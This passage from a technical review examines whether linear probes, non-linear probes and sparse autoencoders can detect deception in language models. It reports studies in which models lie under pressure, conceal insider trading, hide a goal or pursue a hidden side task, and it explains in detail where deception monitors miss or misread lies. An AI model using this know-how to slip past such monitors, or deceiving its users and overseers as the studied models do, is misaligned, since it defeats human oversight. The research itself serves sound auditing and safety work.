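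score = uB + vA + c

where u and v are the weights that the probe ends up giving to belief and assertion. Let the probe flag an answer when the score is above zero. To be right every time, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

| Case | B | A | Correct verdict | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere denial | 0 | 0 | Honest | c ≤ 0 |
| Sincere assertion | 1 | 1 | Honest | u + v + c ≤ 0 |
| Lying denial | 1 | 0 | Lie | u + c > 0 |
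| Lying assertion | 0 | 1 | Lie | v + c > 0 |

Adding the two requirements for honest answers gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0, and adding the two for lies gives u + v + 2c > 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no choice of weights and threshold separates lies from honest answers.

If the four cases are equally common, the best such probe gets three of them right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because, whatever u and v are, lies score higher than honest answers in half of the four comparisons. Without the constant term, the lies score u and v, and the honest answers score 0 and u + v.

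A test that leaves out some of the four cases can hide this. Among the replies that read "I do not know the answer" in the hazardous-knowledge test of Al Zami and colleagues, a probe that detects only whether the model knows the answer would separate the lies from the honest replies perfectly, because every reply makes the same assertion. The same probe would also flag a model that knows the answer and admits it.

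A linear probe can work on all four cases only if the model itself computes the mismatch or is in some other state that accompanies lying. Two neurons in an MLP block can compute the mismatch, because max(0, B − A) + max(0, A − B) equals 1 for lies and 0 for honest answers. Once the block writes that result to the residual stream as its own direction, a probe can read it. Another such state could be an intention to deceive, which a model may form before it chooses its words.

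There is some evidence that models compute such combinations even without an obvious use for them. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, an online post, describes linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B that could read the exclusive-or of features as unrelated as which name opens a sentence and whether the sentence contains "not". A commenter who tried something similar on another model got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or, which a probe can reach even if the model doesn't represent the exclusive-or. Another commenter suggested that these combinations arise through interference, because a model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is active. A probe that relied on this effect would be reading a weak signal and would have little margin for error.

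Combinations of features can also mislead a probe. Suppose researchers train a probe only on statements about geography, and the model encodes both "lie" and the exclusive-or of "lie" and "not about geography", which is true when exactly one of the two is true. The two features always agree on the training data, so the probe may give them equal weight. On any other topic they are opposites, so with equal weights their sum is the same for lies and honest statements, and the probe does no better than chance. If the probe had given the exclusive-or more weight, it would score honest statements above lies. A participant in the discussion replied that models seem to represent basic features more strongly than these combinations, which would explain why probes often carry over to new topics.

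A model may not encode belief along a single direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites and span two dimensions. Negation adds an exclusive-or, because inserting "not" flips a statement's truth value. A linear probe can still handle several dimensions by weighting all of them. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a single axis computed without training a classifier separated true from false statements in a small Qwen model with an AUROC of 0.938, and a full linear probe on the same activations reached 0.989.

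### The Goldowsky-Dill probe and its correction

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most influential probe for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained on pairs of transcripts. Both transcripts in a pair contain the same factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", written as the model's own reply. The system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one transcript and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers drop the last five tokens, so the probe reads "The blue whale is the…" without the word that would make the statement true or false.

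This design avoids the exclusive-or because the visible words are the same in both copies and the claim is incomplete, so there is no finished assertion to compare with a belief. The copies differ in the instruction and whatever state it puts the model in. Natarajan and colleagues interpret that state as an intention to deceive. It could also be only a record of the instruction, since *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports probes that distinguish such instructions even when the reply gives no answer.

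The probe scores a new reply by averaging the scores of its tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to everyday instructions and reported a recall of at least 96%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by using the threshold calculation in the released code, which differs from the one in the original paper. The paper describes averaging the scores within each reply and then finding the threshold that 1% of replies exceed, but the code pooled the tokens of all the replies and took the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold calculated as the paper describes, recall on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

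The correction changes the threshold but not the scores, so the probe ranks lies and honest answers exactly as before. The scores are still evidence that a linear direction carries information about prompted deception. But at the corrected threshold the probe misses about 27 lies in 100 instead of 4, so the results no longer suggest that it is nearly ready for use. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that recall could change a lot with small choices, such as which layer to read.

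### One direction or many

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tried to count the directions that carry information about deception. They had six Qwen and DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart, deleted its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probe's accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

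The larger models need not have 100 kinds of deception, because an argument for a wrong answer can differ from one for a right answer in many ways, including its vocabulary and how confident it sounds, and each of these differences could supply a direction. Even a single feature can take several rounds to remove. In the two-neuron example, deleting the probe's direction (1, −1) from the "cat" vector (1, 0) leaves (0.5, 0.5), so a second probe can still detect a trace of the feature. Boxo and colleagues also caution that asking a model to defend a wrong answer may not capture true deception. The count shows that deleting one probe's direction is a poor way to remove the information, and that probes trained on the same data need not all find the same direction.

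Natarajan and colleagues asked whether one direction is enough to detect different kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

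| Linear probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

They conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception they fear and build a probe for it. The largest gain from a specialised probe came on questions that a model can answer correctly but is pressured to lie about. The original probe's AUROC on these questions was 0.374, worse than chance, while the probe trained on lying under pressure reached 0.697. In one example, the system prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing, and the original probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive.

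The figure of 0.797 overstates the method's performance, because choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results partly selects for luck. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half, where it again ranked first 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. On artificial datasets built for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8, so matching helps, but unevenly. Cooney and colleagues found no overall benefit when they retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on the more varied contrast pairs from Natarajan's team. Across 31 models, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies went from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

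Linear probes did far better when Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So nearly every dataset has a direction that separates its examples, but that direction is hard to find without labelled lies of the same kind.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a similar gap on a larger model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Linear probes trained on 1,000 examples from another dataset averaged 0.47 on four kinds of lie, while probes trained within each test set averaged 0.93. When the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, the probes from the other dataset scored about 0.13, so they ranked most honest answers above the lies. Reversing the score would give 0.87, but an auditor without labelled lies wouldn't know to reverse it. A stray exclusive-or could produce this reversal. Moustafa and colleagues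 suggest that models represent a fabricated fact and a denial made under safety pressure in opposite ways, and that the artificial training data also contributed to the reversal.

They also tried a quadratic probe, which can multiply activations together. This probe should have an advantage if a model stores belief (B) and assertion (A) but not their mismatch, because with each coded as 0 or 1, B + A − 2AB equals 1 for lies and 0 for honest answers. It averaged 0.42, below the linear probe. This result gives no sign that linearity was the main obstacle, but it is not decisive, because a probe that learns the right formula on one dataset can still fail on another.

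### Linear and non-linear probes compared

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the largest comparison of probe designs. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts include a knowing falsehood. They made most of them by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to an existing conversation. Nearly all the falsehoods are contextual, so the label does not depend on which model reads the transcript.

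Four kinds of probe were trained on activations from the same six layers. The linear probe and the MLP probe (a small neural network) use only the activations at the last token of the reply. The covariance probe also measures how activations vary together across the tokens of the last exchange, and the transformer probe uses attention to combine information across those tokens and layers. In the main test, SHADE-Arena, an agent works on an ordinary task and, in some runs, also on a hidden one the user did not request. The probe has to pick out the steps after the agent starts on the hidden task.

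Every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family. On the larger models the four designs were within 0.05 of each other in AUROC, with one exception. On Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, the linear probe fell behind:

| Probe | Tokens read | Non-linear? | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last one | No | 0.89 |
| MLP | Last one | Yes | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Whole last exchange | Yes | 0.98 |
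| Transformer | Whole last exchange | Yes | 0.98 |

The linear and MLP probes read the same token, so only the comparison between them isolates the effect of non-linearity, which accounts for 0.05 of the 0.09 gap. The rest comes from designs that also read more tokens. Kimi K3's transcripts keep the agent's earlier reasoning, unlike those of most of the other models, but this doesn't explain the gap, because keeping the reasoning for Nemotron-3 gave no advantage to the probes that read more tokens.

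Results on other kinds of falsehood were mixed. When models developed in China made false statements on politically sensitive topics, all four probe designs reached at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. When a supposed answer key led models to argue for an answer they did not believe, the covariance and transformer probes consistently beat the linear and MLP probes. Adding non-linearity at the last token was therefore not enough, which suggests that part of the signal lies in earlier tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the covariance and transformer probes, which read many tokens and also did well on several models fine-tuned to hide a goal.

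The SHADE-Arena results also bear on the exclusive-or. After each step, the researchers ask "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and take the probe's score for "No." minus its score for "Yes." Let B be 1 if the agent did something extra and A be 1 for "Yes." If the activations encoded only A and B, the score would be uB + c for "No." and uB + v + c for "Yes.", where u, v and c are constants. The difference would be −v for every transcript, so the AUROC would be 0.5. Anything else the transcript adds to the score regardless of the answer also cancels out.

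The linear probe's 0.89 on Kimi K3 must therefore come from activations that reflect how the answer relates to the transcript. So this model does much of the comparison itself, and the probe reads the result. That result could represent lying, or only a mismatch between the answer and what came before. A model might also compute such a mismatch when it reads someone else's conversation.

Hollinsworth's findings seem to conflict with Natarajan's, since a single probe trained on 28 families did well on tasks unlike any of them. The training sets may explain much of the difference. Each of Natarajan's probes learned from one pair of instructions and about 200 facts, whereas Hollinsworth's was still improving on SHADE-Arena at 153,000 transcripts. Even if different lies use different directions, a linear probe can add those directions together, provided honest text doesn't activate them too.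 But training on several kinds of lie doesn't guarantee a better probe. Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrication, omission and exaggeration was never the best training data on any test set, though they used only 1,000 examples.

### Which form of the assumption an audit needs

An audit that uses a linear probe needs deception to be linearly accessible in the model being audited. At the layers and tokens the auditor reads, some weighted sum of the activations must be higher when the model is deceptive than when it is honest, whatever it believes and asserts, and other features of the text must not obscure the difference. This doesn't require the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and the weak form doesn't establish it.

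An audit can find a lead even if a linear probe can read only some of a model's lies. There is good evidence that probes can do this for prompted lies in large models. Cooney and colleagues found that their detectors' balanced accuracy on prompted lies rose with the model's general capability, which suggests that the signal becomes easier to read as models improve. Even after extensive tuning, though, their best single-layer detector for GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

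An auditor can conclude that deception is absent only if a linear probe can read every kind of deception they are worried about, and the probe they use covers all of them. Nobody has shown this. For example, a direction that tracks the mismatch between what a model believes and what it asserts may not detect an omission. When Zhang and colleagues expanded their target from explicit false claims to include concealment and evasive wording, recall at a 2% false-positive rate dropped from 56.8% to 35.9%.

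A non-linear probe does not need deception to be encoded linearly, only for the information to be present in some form. But a more flexible probe can also fit accidents of its training data in more ways, and it still needs labelled lies. Auditors can check whether either kind of probe reads more than belief and assertion separately by testing it on equal numbers of sincere assertions, sincere denials, lying assertions and lying denials. On this test, a linear probe with access only to belief and assertion cannot get an AUROC above 0.5.

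## Does an accurate probe read deception, or something that accompanies it?

As with the Bird Labs denials, a probe can score perfectly by detecting some other difference that accompanies the lies. The name "deception probe" describes what the researchers meant to measure, which may not be what the probe detects.

Probes have repeatedly detected such accompanying differences. Natarajan and colleagues recount that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones misclassified the same statements once researchers negated them. A later classifier, built to detect dishonesty, seemed mostly to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

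### A game in which two labels coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu studies the extreme case, in which two labels agree on every training example. He calls this perfect aliasing. In his game, a system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each trial sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter the model is about to write.

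| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. A probe for the prescribed answer would get the same activations and the same labels, so it would end up with the same weights. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Take any two rival trials, one with a true bit of 1 and one with a true bit of 0. If the first scores higher, the pair counts as a success for the probe as a detector of the true bit. If the second scores higher, it counts as a success for the probe as a detector of the prescribed answer. Every pair therefore counts for exactly one of the two, with ties split equally, and

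AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial he tested. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The activations still encoded the true bit, since a probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on them in all three runs. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Because the prescribed answer on rival trials is the opposite of the true bit, a score of 0.006 for the true bit is also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

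The shared labels don't determine which of the two a probe tracks. Two other models, trained on the same game, learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false. In these models, the ally-fitted probe tracked the true bit on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In several models, it failed at the final layer but reached 1.000 at earlier layers. More testing on ally trials wouldn't have exposed the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, two probes fitted under different prompts both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

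Jayabahu notes that the mixed probe was trained on 700 trials and the ally-fitted probe on about 350, and that he did not compare them with equal amounts of data. The result therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

A more serious limit is that the prompt contains the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than something the model worked out. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might give queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and set the bit to 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But that model did not deceive reliably,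 and three attempts to train a model to play this version with reinforcement learning failed.

The mixed probe reads the secret bit rather than detecting lies, so someone would still have to compare the bit with the model's answer to find out whether the answer was false. Being able to read the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. And fitting the mixed probe requires labelled examples of deception, which auditors rarely have.

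Below-chance scores on other tests, such as Natarajan and colleagues' 0.374 on questions that a model is pressured to lie about, may have causes other than aliasing. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains that score. His result means only that a score below 0.5 does not by itself show that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

Aliasing can also affect probes trained on pairs of instructions, like the Goldowsky-Dill probe. Their label is "the instruction was to deceive", which is not quite the same as "the model lied". Suppose the two instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate d₁ under the honest one and d₂ under the deceptive one. The two labels then agree on this share of trials:

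agreement = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

If the model lies 2% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, labeling trials by instruction matches labeling them by whether the model lied on 79% of trials. If the model always obeys, the labels match on every trial, and the data can't show whether a probe detects lying or the instruction. Jayabahu trained probes on the instruction and tested whether they could tell the model's lies to rivals from its truthful answers to them under the deceptive instruction. Only two of his five tests had enough answers of both kinds, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

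### Liars' Bench and the wording of a denial

The researcher in Jayabahu's game knows which labels might be confused, but in more realistic tests the confusion can go unnoticed. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is the main public test set for lie detectors. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models generated themselves, according to Al Zami and colleagues. In some of its seven datasets, models try to convince a user of something false about themselves, conceal insider trading, or lie about facts on instruction. Two others use models fine-tuned to lie, one of which denies knowing the user's gender. On most of the datasets, probes trained on pairs of instructions have a balanced accuracy near chance when the threshold is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

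The other two datasets use hazardous questions about subjects such as biosecurity. In one of them, a model under pressure picks a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals check the answer key on the Llama samples. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies, so some of the supposed lies may be correct answers. If questions with doubtful keys are more common among the supposed lies, a probe could also gain accuracy by detecting features of those questions. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects published results.

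The last dataset, the harm-pressure knowledge reports, is the hardest. It supplied the lies and honest denials that both read "I do not know the answer." Each prompt gives the model a hazardous question and an instruction to say only whether it knows the answer.

For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the dataset contains 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. A denial of knowledge appears in 125 of the lies but in only 135 of the honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, without reading any activations, would therefore catch 90% of the lies and flag 6.75% of the honest answers. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the mean of the recall and one minus the false-positive rate, so this one scores

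½(0.899 + 1 − 0.0675) = 0.916

A probe trained on examples from this dataset reaches 0.97, but it could get most of that score by detecting the wording alone, so the score is not strong evidence that the model's activations reveal lying.

The wording could also explain some failures. Jayabahu compares his result to that of Bürger and colleagues, who found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with whether a sentence contains a negation. Training on negated statements as well separates the two. Moustafa and colleagues tested a probe designed to make this separation on false denials of hazardous knowledge. It scored 0.14 and 0.15 at the two depths they tried, about the same as an ordinary linear probe. Correcting for negation in general apparently doesn't remove whatever makes these denials look honest.

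### Persona directions and a direction for knowledge

Al Zami and colleagues tested whether a detector built without labelled lies could avoid such accidents. They had models play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then subtracted the mean activation for the honest roles from the mean for the deceptive roles to get a persona direction, and scored each reply by how far its activations lie along that direction.

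The published set of roles did poorly on the knowledge reports, so new roles that pretend not to know things were added, along with honest counterparts. The direction built from only the new roles had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 on Llama's reports. It flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials. The balanced accuracy was high only because honest denials are rare in the dataset.

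Al Zami and colleagues compared lies with honest denials that used the same sentence, to remove the effect of wording. The replies still answer different questions, so even a random direction may partly separate them. The researchers therefore scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies and checked whether a detector scored above the middle 95% of those scores.

| Model | Lies / honest denials | Best of three persona directions | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
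|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 / 128 | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

A persona direction clearly scored above the random range only on Mistral. None did on Llama or Qwen. On Gemma, the best one only reached the edge of the range, and the test there is weaker because the replies share only their opening sentence and include just 34 lies. Without this baseline, an AUROC of 0.72 would look like a modest success.

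The knowledge direction in the table targets what makes a denial false, which is that the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 that nobody could answer, such as ones about unrecorded private details of real places. They put the same scripted denial after each question and subtracted the mean activation for the unanswerable questions from the mean for the known ones. Because the replies are identical, their wording can't explain the difference.

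This direction beat the random range on Llama and Mistral, narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma. But the known and unanswerable questions differ enough in their text that a classifier given only the text could tell them apart 95% of the time. A second set with matched pairs of questions lowered this to 86% and gave almost the same direction. Questions that nobody can answer also differ from those in the honest denials, which are ordinary questions whose answers the model happens not to know. The results are consistent with the direction tracking the model's knowledge, but do not establish that it does.

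The knowledge direction scored 0.865 on Llama's full set of knowledge reports, but removing the part of it that responds to the wording of denials lowered the score to 0.349. The high score was therefore not evidence that the direction detects lies by reading knowledge. An ordinary probe at the same layer also scored 0.779 on the identical sentences, which is not significantly different from the knowledge direction's score.

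The best of Al Zami and colleagues' six detectors missed most lies when the threshold flagged 1% of honest answers. Averaged over each model's datasets, the best detector caught 47% of lies on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen. When the threshold flagged 10% of honest answers, the best figures rose to 77%, 78%, 59% and 17%. A detector can therefore fail in practice even if it responds to the right property.

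### Honest text that looks deceptive

Another way to find out what a probe reads is to test it on honest text that resembles a lie. Vansh Gupta, Peter Nutter and colleagues did this in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms such as deception. They tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and the other on scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie.

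Every reply in the new tests was labelled honest. In one test, the model and the user play "Wrong Answers Only", and the model explains that the Eiffel Tower is a giant trellis for flamenco-dancing vines. In another, the model plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student with a false excuse, and recites the line the user gave it. In both, the user knows that the model is playing a game or acting.

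| Test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% for both probes |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
| A visiting alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play framing, false content, or deception as a topic, but not to an intention to deceive. The recital test supports this most directly, because the actor repeats the words of the original lie without misleading anyone.

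The other results are harder to interpret. In one example from the alien test, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country on Earth, so the false-positive rate may be low partly because some of the alien's statements are true. The labels are also open to dispute. Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-playing flat-earther's denial as a lie, and by that rule some of the peasant's false beliefs would be lies too. The instruction probe's 4% would then mean that it missed most of the lies, and the role-play probe's 96% would mean that most of its detections were correct.

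All the replies in these tests are labelled honest, so the tests measure false alarms, not whether the probes still catch real lies. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues caution that the results for these two probes may not hold for other designs, training sets or models.

### Controls that would support the reading "deception"

No single test can show that a probe reads deception, but each of the following rules out or weakens a particular alternative.

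| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Training and test data in which the possible labels disagree | The probe reads another label, such as the prescribed answer |
| Lies and honest replies in the same words | The probe reads phrasing |
| Random directions scored on the same replies | Almost any direction would separate these groups |
| Honest jokes, fiction and recitals | The probe reads falsehood, role-play or the topic of deception |
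| Replies that the tested model wrote itself | The probe works only on scripted text |
| The same transcript read by the model without its lying adapter | The text gives the lie away |

Researchers can make labels disagree only if they know which ones a probe might confuse. Cooney and colleagues trained a follow-up probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". Their training data includes models that lie and then either confess or deny it. A "no" can therefore come from an honest model or a lying one, so the probe can't rely on the answer word alone. But the researchers discarded false confessions by honest models, so every "yes" in the data still follows a lie.

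Random directions are a weak baseline for a detector built from role-play, because any set of roles might produce a useful direction. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also built directions from 35 randomly chosen roles. Their extended persona direction, which adds new roles to the published ones, outperformed these on average over Llama's datasets, but not on the knowledge reports. The average result is evidence that the choice of deceptive and honest roles matters. However, adding the new roles raised the average AUROC by 0.101, which was within the range of improvement from adding random roles.

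The Goldowsky-Dill probe was trained on scripted statements, but a model may process a lie it is composing differently from one a researcher has written for it. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on 3,285 replies that Llama wrote itself (on-policy data) instead of scripted pairs, its mean AUROC over five datasets rose from 0.778 to 0.878. But its AUROC on the identical denials fell from 0.779 to 0.686, below the top of the random range. The higher mean therefore doesn't show that the probe learned to detect lying itself.

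Removing the adapter exposed another false success. The knowledge direction scored 0.943 on a version of Llama fine-tuned to answer falsely when a greeting acts as a trigger. It scored 0.937 when the original model, without the adapter, read the same transcripts, although that model had told none of the lies. The trigger is visible in the text, so this fine-tune can't be used to test whether a detector reads the liar's internal state. The fine-tune that hides the user's gender is a better test. The direction scored 0.861 on it with the adapter and 0.629 without, but the top of the random range was 0.824, and the direction scored only 0.440 on Mistral's version of the same fine-tune.

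A single test also needs to combine these controls. The identical denials keep the wording fixed but let the question vary, and Jayabahu's matched trials keep nearly everything fixed but use single-letter answers. A stronger test, which none of these studies includes, would use longer replies and vary only whether the model believes what it says. The probe would still have to pass that test on the audited model, because the knowledge direction's results differed across four models under the same procedure.

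### When a correlate is good enough

Much of this may not matter for the weak hope, because a correlate of lying can still help auditors find problems. If a probe flags the log of an agent that has falsified a report, the auditor will read the log, and it makes little difference whether the probe detected the falsehood or the agent's evasive tone.

Al Zami and colleagues found a useful correlate of deception. They built a persona direction from sycophantic roles, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and blunt ones, such as a critic. None of the roles was deceptive. With the knowledge reports left out, this direction averaged 0.936 on Llama's lies, higher than the extended persona direction's 0.917.

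A probe that reads a correlate of deception may even catch deception that a true lie detector would miss. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some of them reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Such statements contain no falsehood for a lie detector to detect, but a probe that responds to evasiveness might still fire.

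A probe that responds to a correlate of deception raises extra false alarms, but these are often manageable. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, and that a probe catches 90 of them and flags 1% of honest replies. About 8% of its alarms are then real. If 2,000 of the honest replies are jokes or role-play, and the probe flags 90% of those, the share falls to about 3%. But a person or a language model reading the transcripts could dismiss most of the extra alarms quickly, because the joke or role-play is usually visible in the text.

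Misses are harder to deal with because nothing prompts anyone to read the transcript. On Llama's knowledge reports, the same sycophancy direction scored 0.167, so it usually ranked honest answers above lies. An auditor who used it to decide which replies to read first would have read most of those lies last.

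## Do sparse autoencoders find the features an auditor needs?

An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't label examples to train a probe, but can still search the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for candidate features. To rely on that dictionary, the auditor needs it to be reproducible, meaning that someone else who trained an SAE on the same model would find the same features. To conclude that the model lacks a feature, the auditor also needs the dictionary to be complete enough to include that feature if the model had it.

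### How an SAE works

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation h into a code z, which has one number for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds the results, which gives a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions. In the simplest design, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries are inactive on any one token. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average over many tokens of

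loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the numbers in z, and it penalises the SAE for using many entries. TopK, a common newer design, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in z.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 3 if the text is deceptive, the second is 4 if it is about finance, and both are otherwise 0. The dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and λ is 0.1. The SAE can rebuild the activation of a deceptive text about finance, (3, 4), as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a penalty of 0.7. It can also use 5 times the third direction, for a penalty of 0.5. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the cheaper one. An encoder can produce the cheaper code for every kind of text:

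| Text | Activation | Entry 1: max(0, h₁ − ¾h₂) | Entry 2: max(0, h₂ − 4/3·h₁) | Entry 3: max(0, 5/3·h₁ + 5/4·h₂ − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, not finance | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, finance | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Deceptive, finance | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every text that activates entry 1 is deceptive, so an auditor would reasonably name the entry "deception". But it does not activate when the model deceives someone about finance. Researchers call this absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a real case in Gemma-2-2B, where an entry for words beginning with S does not activate on "short" because that word has its own entry. On this kind of spelling test, the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries, cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The survey includes no measurement of the rate for deception.

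### How entries get their descriptions

Researchers often call each dictionary entry a feature, although it may not match any feature that the model uses. A language model can describe an entry based on the texts that activate it most. Researchers can then score the description by testing whether a language model can use it to predict which other texts activate the entry. With this approach, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found entries in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking without labelling any examples in advance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that these are selected successes, and that nobody measured how well the entries would work as monitors.

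A convincing description is weak evidence that an entry is meaningful. In an experiment described in the survey, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the sentences that scored highest along directions in an older language model, BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. So even a random direction tends to pick out sentences that look related.

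DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether SAE features fire as their descriptions suggest when a model lies. They gave 38 models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one team and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Every model lied at least once. They then examined the lies with a public set of SAEs for Gemma models. Of the features they expected to fire, only one, described as "secrecy in interactions", did so reliably. Features described as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" usually did not fire. These features may respond to writing about deception, such as a story of betrayal, rather than to the model's own lying.

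These findings are preliminary, and a lie told as part of a game may not activate the same entries as other lies. In a separate test on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the descriptions and found that overall patterns of SAE activity separated replies that made the illegal trade from refusals. However, the entries that differed most were for features such as "quantity fields in structured data" and trade execution code, so the separation may only reflect that one group of replies contained a trade.

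### Would another auditor find the same feature?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the entries of two SAEs' dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. An entry counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries. Two dictionaries of 32,000 entries for a much smaller model shared 42%, and even after nine runs on that model, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary appeared in no other.

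Some entries that appeared in only one of the two runs had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. An auditor who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable entries by chance.

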